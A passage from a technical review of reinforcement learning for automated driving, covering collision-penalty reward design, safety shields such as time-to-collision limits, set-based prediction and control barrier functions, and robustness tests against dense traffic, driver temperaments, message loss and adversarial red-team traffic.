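Despite a penalty that looks severe, the reward still favours trying at risks of up to one crash in 67 attempts. A commuter who took that risk twice every working day would crash about every seven weeks. For the reward to favour trying only at risks of up to one crash in a million attempts, the collision penalty would have to be about 150 million.

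Knox and colleagues estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard does not apply.

The limit is the highest risk the reward can justify, and a policy may drive much more safely. Suppose the car can wait, with a 90% chance of a later gap that carries no risk. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 points, and trying now is better only if the risk is below about 0.15%. The full 1.5% applies when the car has no better option, for example at the end of a ramp beside a full lane.

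Knox and colleagues also criticise rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Thirteen of the 19 papers included terms like these. A penalty for lane changes, for instance, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Such terms can create loopholes, as with the cars that swerved round the penalty line at a red light.

Rewarding partial progress also has a drawback. In the staged reward of Yan and colleagues, a car earns as much for entering the lane next to the ramp as for entering the ramp lane. A car that always reaches the adjacent lane but never exits would therefore earn the same from these two terms as one that exits half the time and otherwise stays in its original lane.

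### Other ways to set the balance

Most developers adjust the weights until the policy drives well. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and so had Yao and colleagues. This approach has a strong practical justification, because a collision penalty that is too large can teach an untrained car to stand still, as happened to Bouton and colleagues. But the resulting weights may suit only the road and the algorithm used for tuning. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the final collision penalty in advance, based on the risk people accept, and gradually raising the penalty to that value as the car improves.

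They also suggest using money as the common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would have an expected cost of $11.60. If missing an exit cost a passenger $5 in time and fuel, the reward would favour a manoeuvre to reach the exit only if the risk of a death were below about one in 2.3 million. Injuries, damage and discomfort would need prices too, and people may disagree about them.

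Another approach takes safety out of the sum and makes it a constraint. The program maximises the return J, subject to a limit d on the expected safety cost C:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the weight is adjusted automatically during training. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a multiplier that starts at 1 and a separate network that estimates the cost. The developer can choose a limit such as one crash in 1,000 merges, which is easier to discuss than a penalty of 10,000 points. However, the constraint applies to the average over the training traffic, so it does not rule out any particular dangerous merge. A very low limit is also hard to enforce, because a crash that happens once in a million merges may never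 occur during training.

A program can also learn the reward from people, either from recorded driving or by asking them which of two drives they prefer. Comfort seems a good candidate, since the equation that de Winkel and colleagues fitted to people's ratings predicts discomfort from acceleration, jerk and direction. For driving as a whole, the developer usually still has to choose which quantities the reward may include, and the program learns only their weights. The learned reward is also hard to check without already knowing how good driving should score. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same checks to learned rewards, including the comparison between the crash and the parked car.

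## Safety shields that overrule the learned controller

A crash penalty or a limit on the average crash rate makes dangerous actions rarer, but neither stops the car from taking one. The reward may also have loopholes, like the one that let cars swerve round red lights, or teach a car to stand still. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even with a correct reward, the policy can act dangerously in situations that never came up in training. A policy can also earn a good reward without being safe. In a test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded program learning to cross a small grid without slipping into lava earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

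Many designers therefore add a *safety shield*, a separate module between the policy and the car that checks each proposed action and either passes it on or substitutes another. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state and leaves a permitted action unchanged. The priority-based supervisor of Chen and colleagues is a shield of this kind.

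A shield must look beyond the next moment, because a car closing quickly on a queue may still be 10 m away and already unable to avoid a collision. A sound shield therefore permits an action only if every state that could follow also has a permitted action. A car that starts in a state with a permitted action will then always have a safe action available. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues allow the check to reject safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one.

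A shield can change an action in three ways. Suppose the policy gives "lane right" a probability of 0.5, "hold speed" 0.3 and "slow down" 0.2, while another car is alongside on the right. *Masking* removes "lane right" before the policy chooses and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. *Replacement* lets the policy choose, then swaps "lane right" for a safe action, such as braking, if the policy picked it. *Projection* suits continuous actions and picks the safe value nearest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s² and the safe limit is 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

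Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared all three shielding methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. None of the shielded controllers broke the safety limits, while the unshielded ones still did so after training had settled. Replacement performed best on average. Projection sometimes found no solution because of small numerical errors, so it needed a backup controller.

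### Fixed distances and time-to-collision limits

The simplest shields compare a distance or a time with a fixed limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for a simulated highway that keeps the car at least 20 m from other vehicles and forbids a lane change when another car is alongside. Computing the shield took 0.1 to 50 seconds, depending on the number of lanes and whether the car could change speed, so it has to be computed before the drive. The 20 m limit does not grow with speed. At 30 m/s the car covers that distance in two thirds of a second, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required a gap of 10 m to 93 m at that speed, depending on the assumptions.

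A time-to-collision (TTC) limit takes speed into account. The shield that Yin and colleagues tested allows a lane change only if the TTC to the vehicles in front and behind in the new lane is at least two seconds. For speed changes within a lane, the limit is one second. The check uses only gaps and speeds, so it is easy to run in a car.

A shield based on time-to-collision (TTC) guarantees little, because TTC is infinite between cars at the same speed. The shield would let a car change lanes 10 m behind another when both drive at 28 m/s. If the car in front then brakes hard, and the car behind brakes equally hard one second later, the car behind needs 28 m more road to stop but has only the 10 m gap.

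### Predicting every position other cars could reach

A stricter shield accounts for everything other drivers could do. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020) for a policy that could change lanes left or right or stay in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates paths lasting up to 2.7 seconds, and another program calculates every area that nearby vehicles could occupy in that time, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backwards. The shield permits the choice if at least one path avoids all these areas and the car could still brake safely at the end. If no choice passes, a provably safe cruise controller takes over.

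The areas that other cars could occupy grow quickly. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 11.5 m/s² stops within 2.7 seconds, about 42 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the shield assumes that other cars can brake this hard, it has to treat that whole stretch as possibly occupied, so it may reject a gap that a human driver would use.

If the assumed limits hold, the shield guarantees that the car will not cause a collision. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's formula for a safe following distance assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s². A car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s then needs a gap of 31 m. On a wet road where both cars can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 51 m.

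They tested the shield on recordings of German highway traffic, each about 12 seconds long. In each recording, they replaced one vehicle with the learned controller, whose goal was to reach the spot where that vehicle had ended up.

| Policy | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, network with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No shield, network without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Shield, network with memory | 0% | 87.5% |
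| Shield, network without memory | 0% | 75.4% |

The recorded cars could not react to the controller, so the results exclude collisions it did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind. Human drivers had reached every goal, which suggests that cautious driving explains many of the goals the car missed. However, some of those drivers had driven closer than the safe distance, which the shield would not have allowed. The car's average speeds were almost the same as the human drivers'.

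### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe states. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require the controller to satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. The car may use up its margin quickly while it has plenty, but more and more slowly near the edge. Earlier versions did not let the margin shrink at all, which ruled out a lot of safe driving.

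For car following, one choice is h = gap − 1.5v − 5, with the gap in metres and the car's speed v in m/s. With α(h) = 0.2h, the condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration a:

$$a \le \frac{0.2\,h - \Delta v}{1.5}$$

Here Δv is the closing speed. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 37.5 | 1.7 m/s² |
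| 60 m | 17.5 | −1.0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 2.5 | −3.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | −27.5 | −7.0 m/s² |

If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the shield allows it when the gap is 80 m but makes the car brake gently when the gap is 60 m. Replacing 0.2 with 1 would let the car keep its speed until the gap was 47.5 m, but the car would then have to brake harder.

Ames and colleagues use the condition in adaptive cruise control, where it takes priority over reaching the desired speed. A car that starts in a safe state stays in one if some available action always satisfies the condition and the controller always takes such an action. The example above does not fully meet these requirements. At h = 0 and a closing speed of 15 m/s, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is harder than many cars can brake on many roads. A driver who cuts in can also put the car outside the safe states immediately, as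 in the last row. The formula then requires an emergency stop, although braking at 0.9 m/s² would be enough to avoid the car in front if that car kept its speed.

The safety guarantee also depends on the car braking as the model predicts. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a barrier function on a full-size connected truck with a hand-designed controller. The truck kept a safe distance in simulation but not in real tests, because the model had simplified the braking system. After the team measured the error and added a margin for it, the real truck kept a safe distance. The resulting guarantee is weaker but more realistic, because it allows the truck to leave the original safe states by a limited amount that depends on the size of the error.

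The four checks therefore depend on quite different assumptions:

| Check | What it guarantees | Braking | Sensing | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | The car keeps the chosen distance | Matches the model | Correct positions | Behave as modelled |
| TTC limit | No collision within the time limit | Ignored | Correct gaps and speeds | Keep a constant speed and course |
| Set-based prediction | The car causes no collision | Within the assumed limits | Correct data on all nearby vehicles | Obey the assumed physical limits and traffic rules |
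| Barrier function | The car stays in the safe states | Strong enough, and as modelled | Correct gap and speeds, or errors within a planned margin | Do not push the car out of the safe states |

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out that a provably safe car also needs a verified perception system, because a shield cannot protect the car from another vehicle that is missing from its data.

### Joining a platoon with a penalty or with a shield

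Yin and colleagues compared a safety term inside the reward with a shield outside it. In their task, a CAV joins a platoon, a line of CAVs driving close together at the same speed. The simulated two-lane highway reserves the inner lane for platoons, and the outer lane carries equal numbers of CAVs and human-driven cars. A CAV in the outer lane has to move in directly behind the last car of a chosen platoon, after which a standard controller closes the gap to 5 m. The CAV is usually ahead of its target, so it has to slow down, let the platoon pass and then change lanes.

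Every half second, the policy receives 15 numbers that describe the speeds, gaps and lanes around the car. It can make the car change lanes at its current speed, or keep it in its lane with one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s².

Three algorithms were trained for a million decisions each: deep Q-learning (DQN), double deep Q-learning (DDQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN tends to overestimate the value of actions because it always takes the highest of several noisy estimates. DDQN reduces this error by choosing the best action with one network and estimating its value with another. Training took 46.8 hours for DQN, 18.9 for DDQN and 12.1 for PPO.

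In the first version, the reward included a risk penalty. A successful join earned 100 points but lost 100 if the time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead or behind in the platoon lane was under two seconds. A TTC under one second in the outer lane reduced the reward by 50 points. A risky join therefore scored about zero, which was still better than the 50-point penalty for failing to join.

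With this penalty, PPO completed more than 97.5% of joins at every traffic level, and fewer than 1% ended in a collision. It usually took a little longer to join than the others. DQN and DDQN completed fewer than 90% when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour. Most of their failed attempts ended in the wrong position or ran out of road. Without the penalty, these failures were much rarer, but collisions were generally more common.

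In the second version, the policies were trained without the risk penalty, and the time-to-collision (TTC) shield was placed between the policy and the car. The tests used 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane and four traffic levels in the outer lane.

| Outcome | Algorithm | 500 vehicles/h | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | DQN | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
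| | DDQN | 97.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| | PPO | 94.4% | 96.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Abandoned | DQN | 6.1% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| | DDQN | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| | PPO | 5.2% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The collision rate was 0.0% in eleven of the twelve cases and 0.1% in the other, PPO in the heaviest traffic. Another 0.1% to 0.4% of attempts failed. Yin and colleagues explain that the shield made vehicles abandon attempts that would have ended in collisions, along with a few joins that would have succeeded with a TTC under two seconds.

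For PPO, using the shield instead of the penalty removed almost all collisions but lowered the share of completed joins by up to about three percentage points. DQN and DDQN completed more joins than before, but the shield probably contributed little to this, since their failures had already become much rarer without the penalty. The results do not include a policy with both the penalty and the shield, so it is unclear whether the two would work better together.

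Abandoning a join does little harm, because the car stays in the outer lane and can try again later. The same abandonment rate of 2.8% to 8.3% would be more serious at the end of an on-ramp, where the car would have to stop.

### Assurance and caution

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues argue that a controller needs hard safety guarantees during both training and use when a failure would be disastrous, as in driving. Training on a reward cannot provide these guarantees, even if the policy scores well.

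In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tests the same trained DQN policy with and without a shield. The shield gives each episode a budget for driving close to other vehicles and divides what is left by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step, and if the car has used 8 after 50 steps, it falls to 0.04. The shield also tightens the limit in dense or quickly changing traffic. In the merging test, it cut the collision rate from 11.2% to 1.2%. In one set of merging tests, the shielded car came closer to other vehicles than the unshielded one, with a minimum distance of 19.8 m compared with 25.4 m, so keeping a greater distance does not explain its lower collision rate.

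Critics reply that many shields make cars timid. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff acknowledge that their car drove more cautiously than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic. *RECREG* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier method that learned which states were safe. That method could underestimate the safe region and so overrule the policy unnecessarily. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a car could satisfy its shield by standing at the roadside forever. Better predictions of other drivers' behavior would allow smaller safety margins, but the safety guarantee would then depend on those predictions.

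Shields can also fail when no safe action exists. Tomashevskiy proves that his shield keeps every step within its limit, but only if at least one available action does so. The limit is also on closeness to other vehicles, not on collisions. That may be why 1.2% of the merging runs still ended in a crash. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) describes having no solution and being too cautious as known problems of barrier functions, and adjusts the function to changing control limits.

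*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports what may happen when a planner has no way around this problem. Its small language model, part of which is trained with PPO, reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes. A planner then calculates steering and acceleration for the next two seconds under barrier conditions. If no solution satisfies them all, *slack variables* let the planner violate a condition slightly, with a penalty. Two comparison systems also used safety planners, but without slack variables. Each system drove 100 runs of 60 seconds at each traffic density, and a run succeeded if there was no collision and the planner always found a solution.

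| System | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL, with slack | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| SO-DM, without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM, without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |

Shu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the rival systems mainly to the missing slack, which left their planners without a solution or too slow to brake. The evidence is indirect, because the rivals also chose their lanes differently and the success rate does not separate collisions from unsolvable problems. They did not test their own system without slack, but in harder traffic they tested a version with a smaller penalty for breaking the conditions. Its success rate fell from 97.5% to 90% on four lanes, and from 80% to 77.5% in the densest traffic on five. Slack keeps the planner working, but the barrier condition is then no longer a hard limit, so its guarantee no longer holds. In dense traffic,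 16% of LA-RL's runs still failed.

The third objection is that a shield can hide a bad policy. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff switched off the shield for policies that had trained with it, those policies crashed in 23% and 27% of the tests, compared with about 1% for policies trained without a shield. The shielded policies had never experienced dangerous situations and the resulting penalties, so they had not learned to avoid those situations. If a sensor fault disabled a shield like this on the road, the policy behind it would be far more dangerous than it had appeared in tests with the shield on.

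This comes partly from how the designers train the policy. Policies trained without a shield but tested with one caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of tests, as often as the better of the two policies trained with the shield. Designers can therefore let the policy learn from its mistakes in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, and add the shield afterwards. Training with the shield took only a third as many steps, but each step took about 49 times as long because the program had to check every possible action.

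If the shield stays on during training, the program also needs to record each intervention correctly. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous lane change and the shield brakes instead. If the program credits the safe result to the lane change, the policy learns that proposing it does no harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action the car actually took. In experiments by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, this helped when the shield used projection but made training worse when it used replacement. Subtracting points each time the shield intervened gave the policy a reason to avoid actions that the shield would block, and it produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both methods.

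## Robustness to unfamiliar drivers, dense traffic and lost messages

A shield protects a car only while its assumptions about other vehicles hold, and a policy learns only from the traffic it meets in training. Robustness is how well a controller's performance holds when conditions differ from those of training. To test this, researchers mostly vary traffic density, the behaviour of human drivers and the messages that reach the car.

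### How robustness differs from average performance

A controller can handle rare events badly with little effect on its average collision rate. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several controllers for a single automated car on a simulated three-lane German motorway. One rival design crashed in 1.4% of episodes in ordinary traffic and in 24.8% when a car 100 to 300 m ahead suddenly braked to a stop. If such braking happened on one drive in 1,000, the average collision rate would rise only from 1.40% to 1.42%.

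Two other numbers describe robustness better. Let C(π, d) be the collision rate of policy π under disturbance d, with $d_0$ for ordinary conditions. The increase and the worst case are

$$\Delta(d) = C(\pi,d) - C(\pi,d_0), \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = \max_{d \in D} C(\pi,d)$$

The increase for the rival design is 23.4 percentage points. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting value, because a controller that already crashes on every drive has an increase of zero. The worst case depends on D, the set of disturbances the tester thought to include.

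Generalisation to new roads is separate from robustness to unfamiliar traffic. The self-play cars of Sisask and colleagues that stopped halfway through tight turns probably failed because the road was unfamiliar, not the traffic. If a tester changes both at once, a failure could come from either.

### Denser traffic and forced lane changes

Yan and colleagues trained their controllers at one traffic density, level C, with 24 vehicles 10 to 20 m apart. They tested the controllers at six densities on a two-lane road, from level A, with 8 other vehicles 20 to 30 m apart, to level F, with 44 vehicles 5 to 10 m apart.

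Plain deep Q-learning drove fast, and its safety fell the most as traffic became denser. Controllers that checked each action against a safe distance did better, but their safety still varied with density. The proposed controller stayed almost free of collisions at every traffic density. Ten people who drove the same road in a motion simulator were less consistent.

These levels are less demanding than they sound, because the other cars moved at 5 to 6 m/s and the controlled car at no more than 10 m/s. At the simulated braking limit of 6 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 10 m/s but 75 m from 30 m/s, so a 5 m gap is harder to handle safely on a fast highway.

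The same study includes a sudden cut-in. When the controlled car comes within a randomly drawn distance (0, 5 or 10 m) of a car in the next lane, that car may force its way over. An aggressive driver does so with probability 1/9, a cautious one with probability 1/27 and a normal one never. With equal numbers of each, about one triggered car in 20 cuts in. Each car gets only one chance per episode. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision.

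| Controller | Two-lane road: ordinary | Forced | Merging: ordinary | Forced | Exiting: ordinary | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-learning | 8.6% | 5.0% | 97.3% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 27.5% |
| Limit on average safety cost | 96.9% | 37.9% | 57.1% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 64.2% |
| Car-following formula takes over | 89.1% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 85.3% | 97.8% | 75.1% |
| Action check | 100% | 38.0% | 100% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 66.6% |
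| Action check with mappings | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 88.5% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% | 92.7% |

On the two-lane road, the controller with an action check went from no collisions to collisions in 62% of episodes. This controller tries actions in order of estimated value and takes the first one that keeps a safe distance. The version with mappings also treats a car near the line between two lanes as if it were in both, so the check can react while the car is still changing lanes. This may explain most of the increase in collision-free episodes from 38.0% to 87.5%.

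The controller with a limit on average safety cost also failed, since limiting the average does not rule out individual crashes. The controller that hands over to a car-following formula lost only 11 points on the two-lane road, but it started lower and almost never took its exit.

With forced lane changes, the car-following controller unexpectedly had fewer collisions while merging, and the controller with a cost limit had fewer while exiting. Forced lane changes are unlikely to make a road safer, so differences between training runs probably explain these results. Yan and colleagues report separate training figures for ordinary and disturbed traffic, which suggests that they trained a separate policy for each. If so, the policies tested with forced lane changes had already been trained with them, and the table does not show how well a policy performs under an unfamiliar disturbance.

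On a three-lane road, the proposed controller had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. Its average speed fell by only 9%. In the middle lane, cars can cut in from both sides. The controller uses a two-lane model for each neighbouring lane and follows the one with the higher predicted reward, so it may respond poorly to a car entering from the other side. In the merging, exiting and two-lane tasks, it had no collisions in training even with forced lane changes, but it crashed in 4.6% to 7.3% of the tests. Yan and colleagues do not explain this difference.

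They also removed parts of the controller and repeated the two-lane test with forced lane changes. The share of episodes free of collisions was 37.7% without the mappings, 38.8% without the group of networks that picks a safe action, and 87.1% without the staged reward. Most of the protection therefore came from the safety rules around the learned policy.

### Drivers with unfamiliar temperaments

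A car that joins a highway meets each driver for only a few seconds. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, consider it almost impossible to infer a driver's temperament in that time. They tested whether policies could cope without this information, using four CAVs among 18 simulated human drivers. A human-driven car had to merge or exit, and the CAVs had to make room for it. Each CAV's reward included the speed and safety of the vehicles around it.

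The researchers adjusted the IDM and MOBIL formulas to produce three temperaments:

| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Desired gap at 25 m/s | 13.5 m | 27 m | 81 m |
| Weight on other drivers' losses | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Braking that a lane change may force on the car behind | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

Conservative drivers leave a merging car long gaps and avoid cutting in. Aggressive drivers leave one-sixth as much space and ignore any braking they cause up to 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake.

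Valiente and colleagues trained policies on merging or exiting among aggressive, moderate, conservative or mixed drivers. They tested each policy in all eight combinations and scored it by

$$A = \tfrac{2}{3}\,C + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 100\left(1 - \frac{DT}{DT_{\max}}\right)$$

where C is the percentage of episodes with a crash, DT is the average distance driven and a lower score is better. A score of 10 can mean crashes in 15% of episodes at full distance, or no crashes and a distance 30% below the maximum. They therefore also reported crashes and distance separately.

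Policies did best among the drivers they had trained with. Policies trained among conservative drivers did worst when tested among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe that these CAVs had learned to rely on the human drivers, who always made room for the merging car. Among aggressive drivers, the CAVs had to open the gap themselves. Policies trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted best, probably because those drivers yielded only some of the time.

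The results also show that a policy that transfers well from one kind of traffic to another may not transfer well in the other direction, so a tester has to check both directions. But all three temperaments come from the same two formulas, and each simulated driver keeps one temperament throughout. Valiente and colleagues did not use data from real drivers, who change their behaviour in response to the cars around them.

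### Predicting what a driver will do

Fang and colleagues instead give the controller a prediction of other drivers' movements. Their car has no radio link to other vehicles. The controller works in four steps:

1. A car-following formula estimates where the vehicles ahead, in the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, will be over the next two seconds.
2. A neural network adjusts these estimates. It learned from 2,325 vehicle paths that drones filmed on a German motorway, and it can produce several possible futures for the same situation.
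3. Another network estimates how likely a human driver in the car's place would be to change lanes. MOBIL supplies a second estimate and rules out lane changes with too small a gap.
4. The learned policy uses these predictions to decide on a lane change every two seconds and on an acceleration every 0.1 seconds.

The next table compares collision rates with those of two other learned controllers. The denser traffic had 1,329 vehicles per hour in each lane instead of 886. In the braking test, the car ahead stopped for three seconds and then drove on.

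| Controller | Ordinary traffic | 50% more traffic | Sudden braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without traffic formulas | 1.4% | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| Learned, with MOBIL | 2.7% | 1.8% | 24.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Denser traffic made little difference to any of the controllers, but their results differed clearly when the car ahead braked suddenly. The two comparison controllers averaged about 158 km/h in ordinary traffic. At that speed, a car needs about 190 m to stop when braking at the permitted 5 m/s². The car ahead was 100 to 300 m away and also covered some distance while braking, so prompt braking would probably have prevented most of these collisions. The proposed controller also changed lanes more often in this test, 1,226 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with 525 and 870 for the other two.

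It is less clear that prediction caused the improvement. The predicted positions were wrong by 4.4 m on average. A driver who accelerates at 1 m/s² travels only 2 m further in two seconds than one who keeps the same speed, so assuming constant speed might often be as accurate. But removing the path predictions raised the collision rate in ordinary traffic from 0.1% to 2.6%, so the policy gained something from them.

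A purely rule-based driver, with IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes, had no collisions in ordinary traffic and averaged 147 km/h, compared with 159 km/h for the proposed controller. Fang and colleagues do not report how it did in denser traffic or under sudden braking, where the comparison would matter most. The simulated drivers all used the same IDM and MOBIL settings, and IDM supplies the first estimate in the prediction, so the braking test exposed the controller to an unfamiliar event but not to unfamiliar drivers.

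### Lost and delayed messages

CAVs can use messages to learn about vehicles their own sensors cannot detect. *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the messages stop. In the intersection scenario, three CAVs cross while another car runs a red light. In the hard highway scenario, five CAVs drive close together with four ordinary cars and one car that brakes hard without warning. The CAVs had trained only on the intersection and an easier highway with three CAVs.

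Messages from other CAVs and from roadside equipment had a range of 100 m. A shield based on control barrier functions checked every action. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Scenario | Shield | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | On | 94% | 44% |
| Intersection | Off | 20% | 20% |
| Hard highway | On | 78% | 48% |
| Hard highway | Off | 0% | 0% |

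All the published test rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 runs per test. On the hard highway, that would mean 39 clean runs with messages and 24 without, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Without the shield, the messages did not change the collision-free rate. They seem to have helped mainly by giving the shield information about more vehicles. At the intersection, a CAV without messages cannot react to the car running the red light until its own sensors detect it, and by then every available action may be unsafe.

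Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained the policies with messages and switched the messages off only for the tests, so the 48% measures a sudden, complete failure of the link. A policy trained without messages might have learned to keep larger gaps, but the experiment cannot show how well it would have done.

Links can also fail partly. *Packet loss* is the share of messages that never arrive, and *delay* is the time the others take to arrive. In 180 milliseconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 5.4 m. If each car sends ten messages a second and half are lost at random, the chance of losing five in a row is about 3%. At 30 m/s, the sender's last known position would then be at least 15 m out of date. A receiver that has the message's send time and the sender's speed can correct for most of this. Even if the sender has been braking at 6 m/s² for half a second, the corrected position is wrong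 by only 0.75 m.

*SIGN-MAPPO* uses time stamps for CAVs at junctions without traffic lights. Each CAV keeps the last valid message about every other vehicle and decides whether to stop or go. It then compares its decision with those sent by other CAVs, and may change "go" to "stop". With delays of 30 to 180 milliseconds and message losses of 10% to 50%, cars took longer to cross, but completion and safety stayed stable. These results may not carry over to merging, because a car can wait for the next message at little risk at a stop line but not near the end of an on-ramp.

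*DCT-MARL* (2025) describes the usual remedies for packet loss in platoons: reusing the last input, filling in missing values from past data, or switching to a simpler backup mode. These can work when few messages are lost but often fail to keep the platoon stable and safe when many are. Most studies also test delay and loss separately, although a blocked or crowded radio channel can cause both. *DCT-MARL* therefore changes which vehicles in the platoon exchange messages as conditions change.

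A false message could be more dangerous than a missing one, because the shield would act on it. In the earlier barrier-function example, a car at 25 m/s follows one at 20 m/s. If the real gap is 45 m, the shield requires braking at 3.0 m/s², but if a message gives the gap as 80 m, the shield allows the car to accelerate at 1.7 m/s². Zhang and colleagues leave noisy and erroneous shared data to future work. A car could check messages against its own sensors, but not for vehicles those sensors cannot see.

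### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Random disturbances rarely produce the worst possible situation, so some testers train other vehicles to create it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, began with a policy that had learned to avoid hitting a car that brakes hard ahead, and that crashed in 5% of tests. They then used RL to train the surrounding cars as attackers, without changing the tested policy.

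The attackers earned reward for collisions and lost reward if they failed to respond when the tested car tried to evade them. A filter removed actions that would break traffic rules or deliberately cause a collision. The attackers could still brake, speed up or change lanes at the worst moment.

With one attacker, the collision rate rose to between 37% and 75%, depending on the algorithm that trained the attacker. With several attackers, it rose to between 55% and 85%. The tested policy was the same each time, so the weaker attackers had failed to exploit some of its weaknesses. A policy that performs well against one set of attackers may therefore still fail against stronger ones.

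These numbers are not estimates of risk on ordinary roads, where drivers rarely coordinate to cause a crash. Chen, Wang and colleagues also did not check whether a careful human driver could have avoided the collisions. If attackers box a car in and the attacker in front brakes hard, there may be no safe action. Replaying each crash with a reference driver, like those in Regulation 157, would show which collisions the policy should have avoided.

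### Robust, or only familiar with the test

Training on a disturbance usually helps with that disturbance, but it may not help with others. Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked a policy that had learned to handle hard braking, and it failed when the braking car also learned to respond to the policy's evasive moves. Valiente and colleagues trained policies among conservative drivers, and these policies failed among aggressive ones. In both cases, the policy had learned to rely on a pattern in the training traffic.

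*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares policies trained with message delays to a policy trained by *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulation at random. The delays were either fixed or varied between zero and five time steps. Longer fixed delays made training less stable, but the policies still reached competitive returns. The paper concludes that modelling the delay, together with a shield, balances safety and efficiency better than domain randomisation alone.

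Some results suggest robustness beyond the training conditions. Policies trained only among moderate drivers adapted well to drivers at both extremes. When Zhang and colleagues moved their CAVs from an easier highway to a harder one with twice as many vehicles, the collision-free rate fell only from 90% to 78%. Fang and colleagues' controller had a collision rate of 1.0% under sudden braking, which apparently was not part of its training. But in all these tests, the simulated drivers still followed the formulas used in training.

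A tester can separate robustness from familiarity by leaving one kind of disturbance out of training and using it only in the test. For hostile traffic, the tester can retrain the policy against the attackers and then train new attackers against the retrained policy. If the collision rate rises again to its old level, the policy has only learned to beat the old attackers. Chen, Wang and colleagues leave retraining against attackers to future work. A policy that meets too many dangerous drivers early in training may also learn to stand still, as happened in dense-traffic experiments by Bouton and colleagues.

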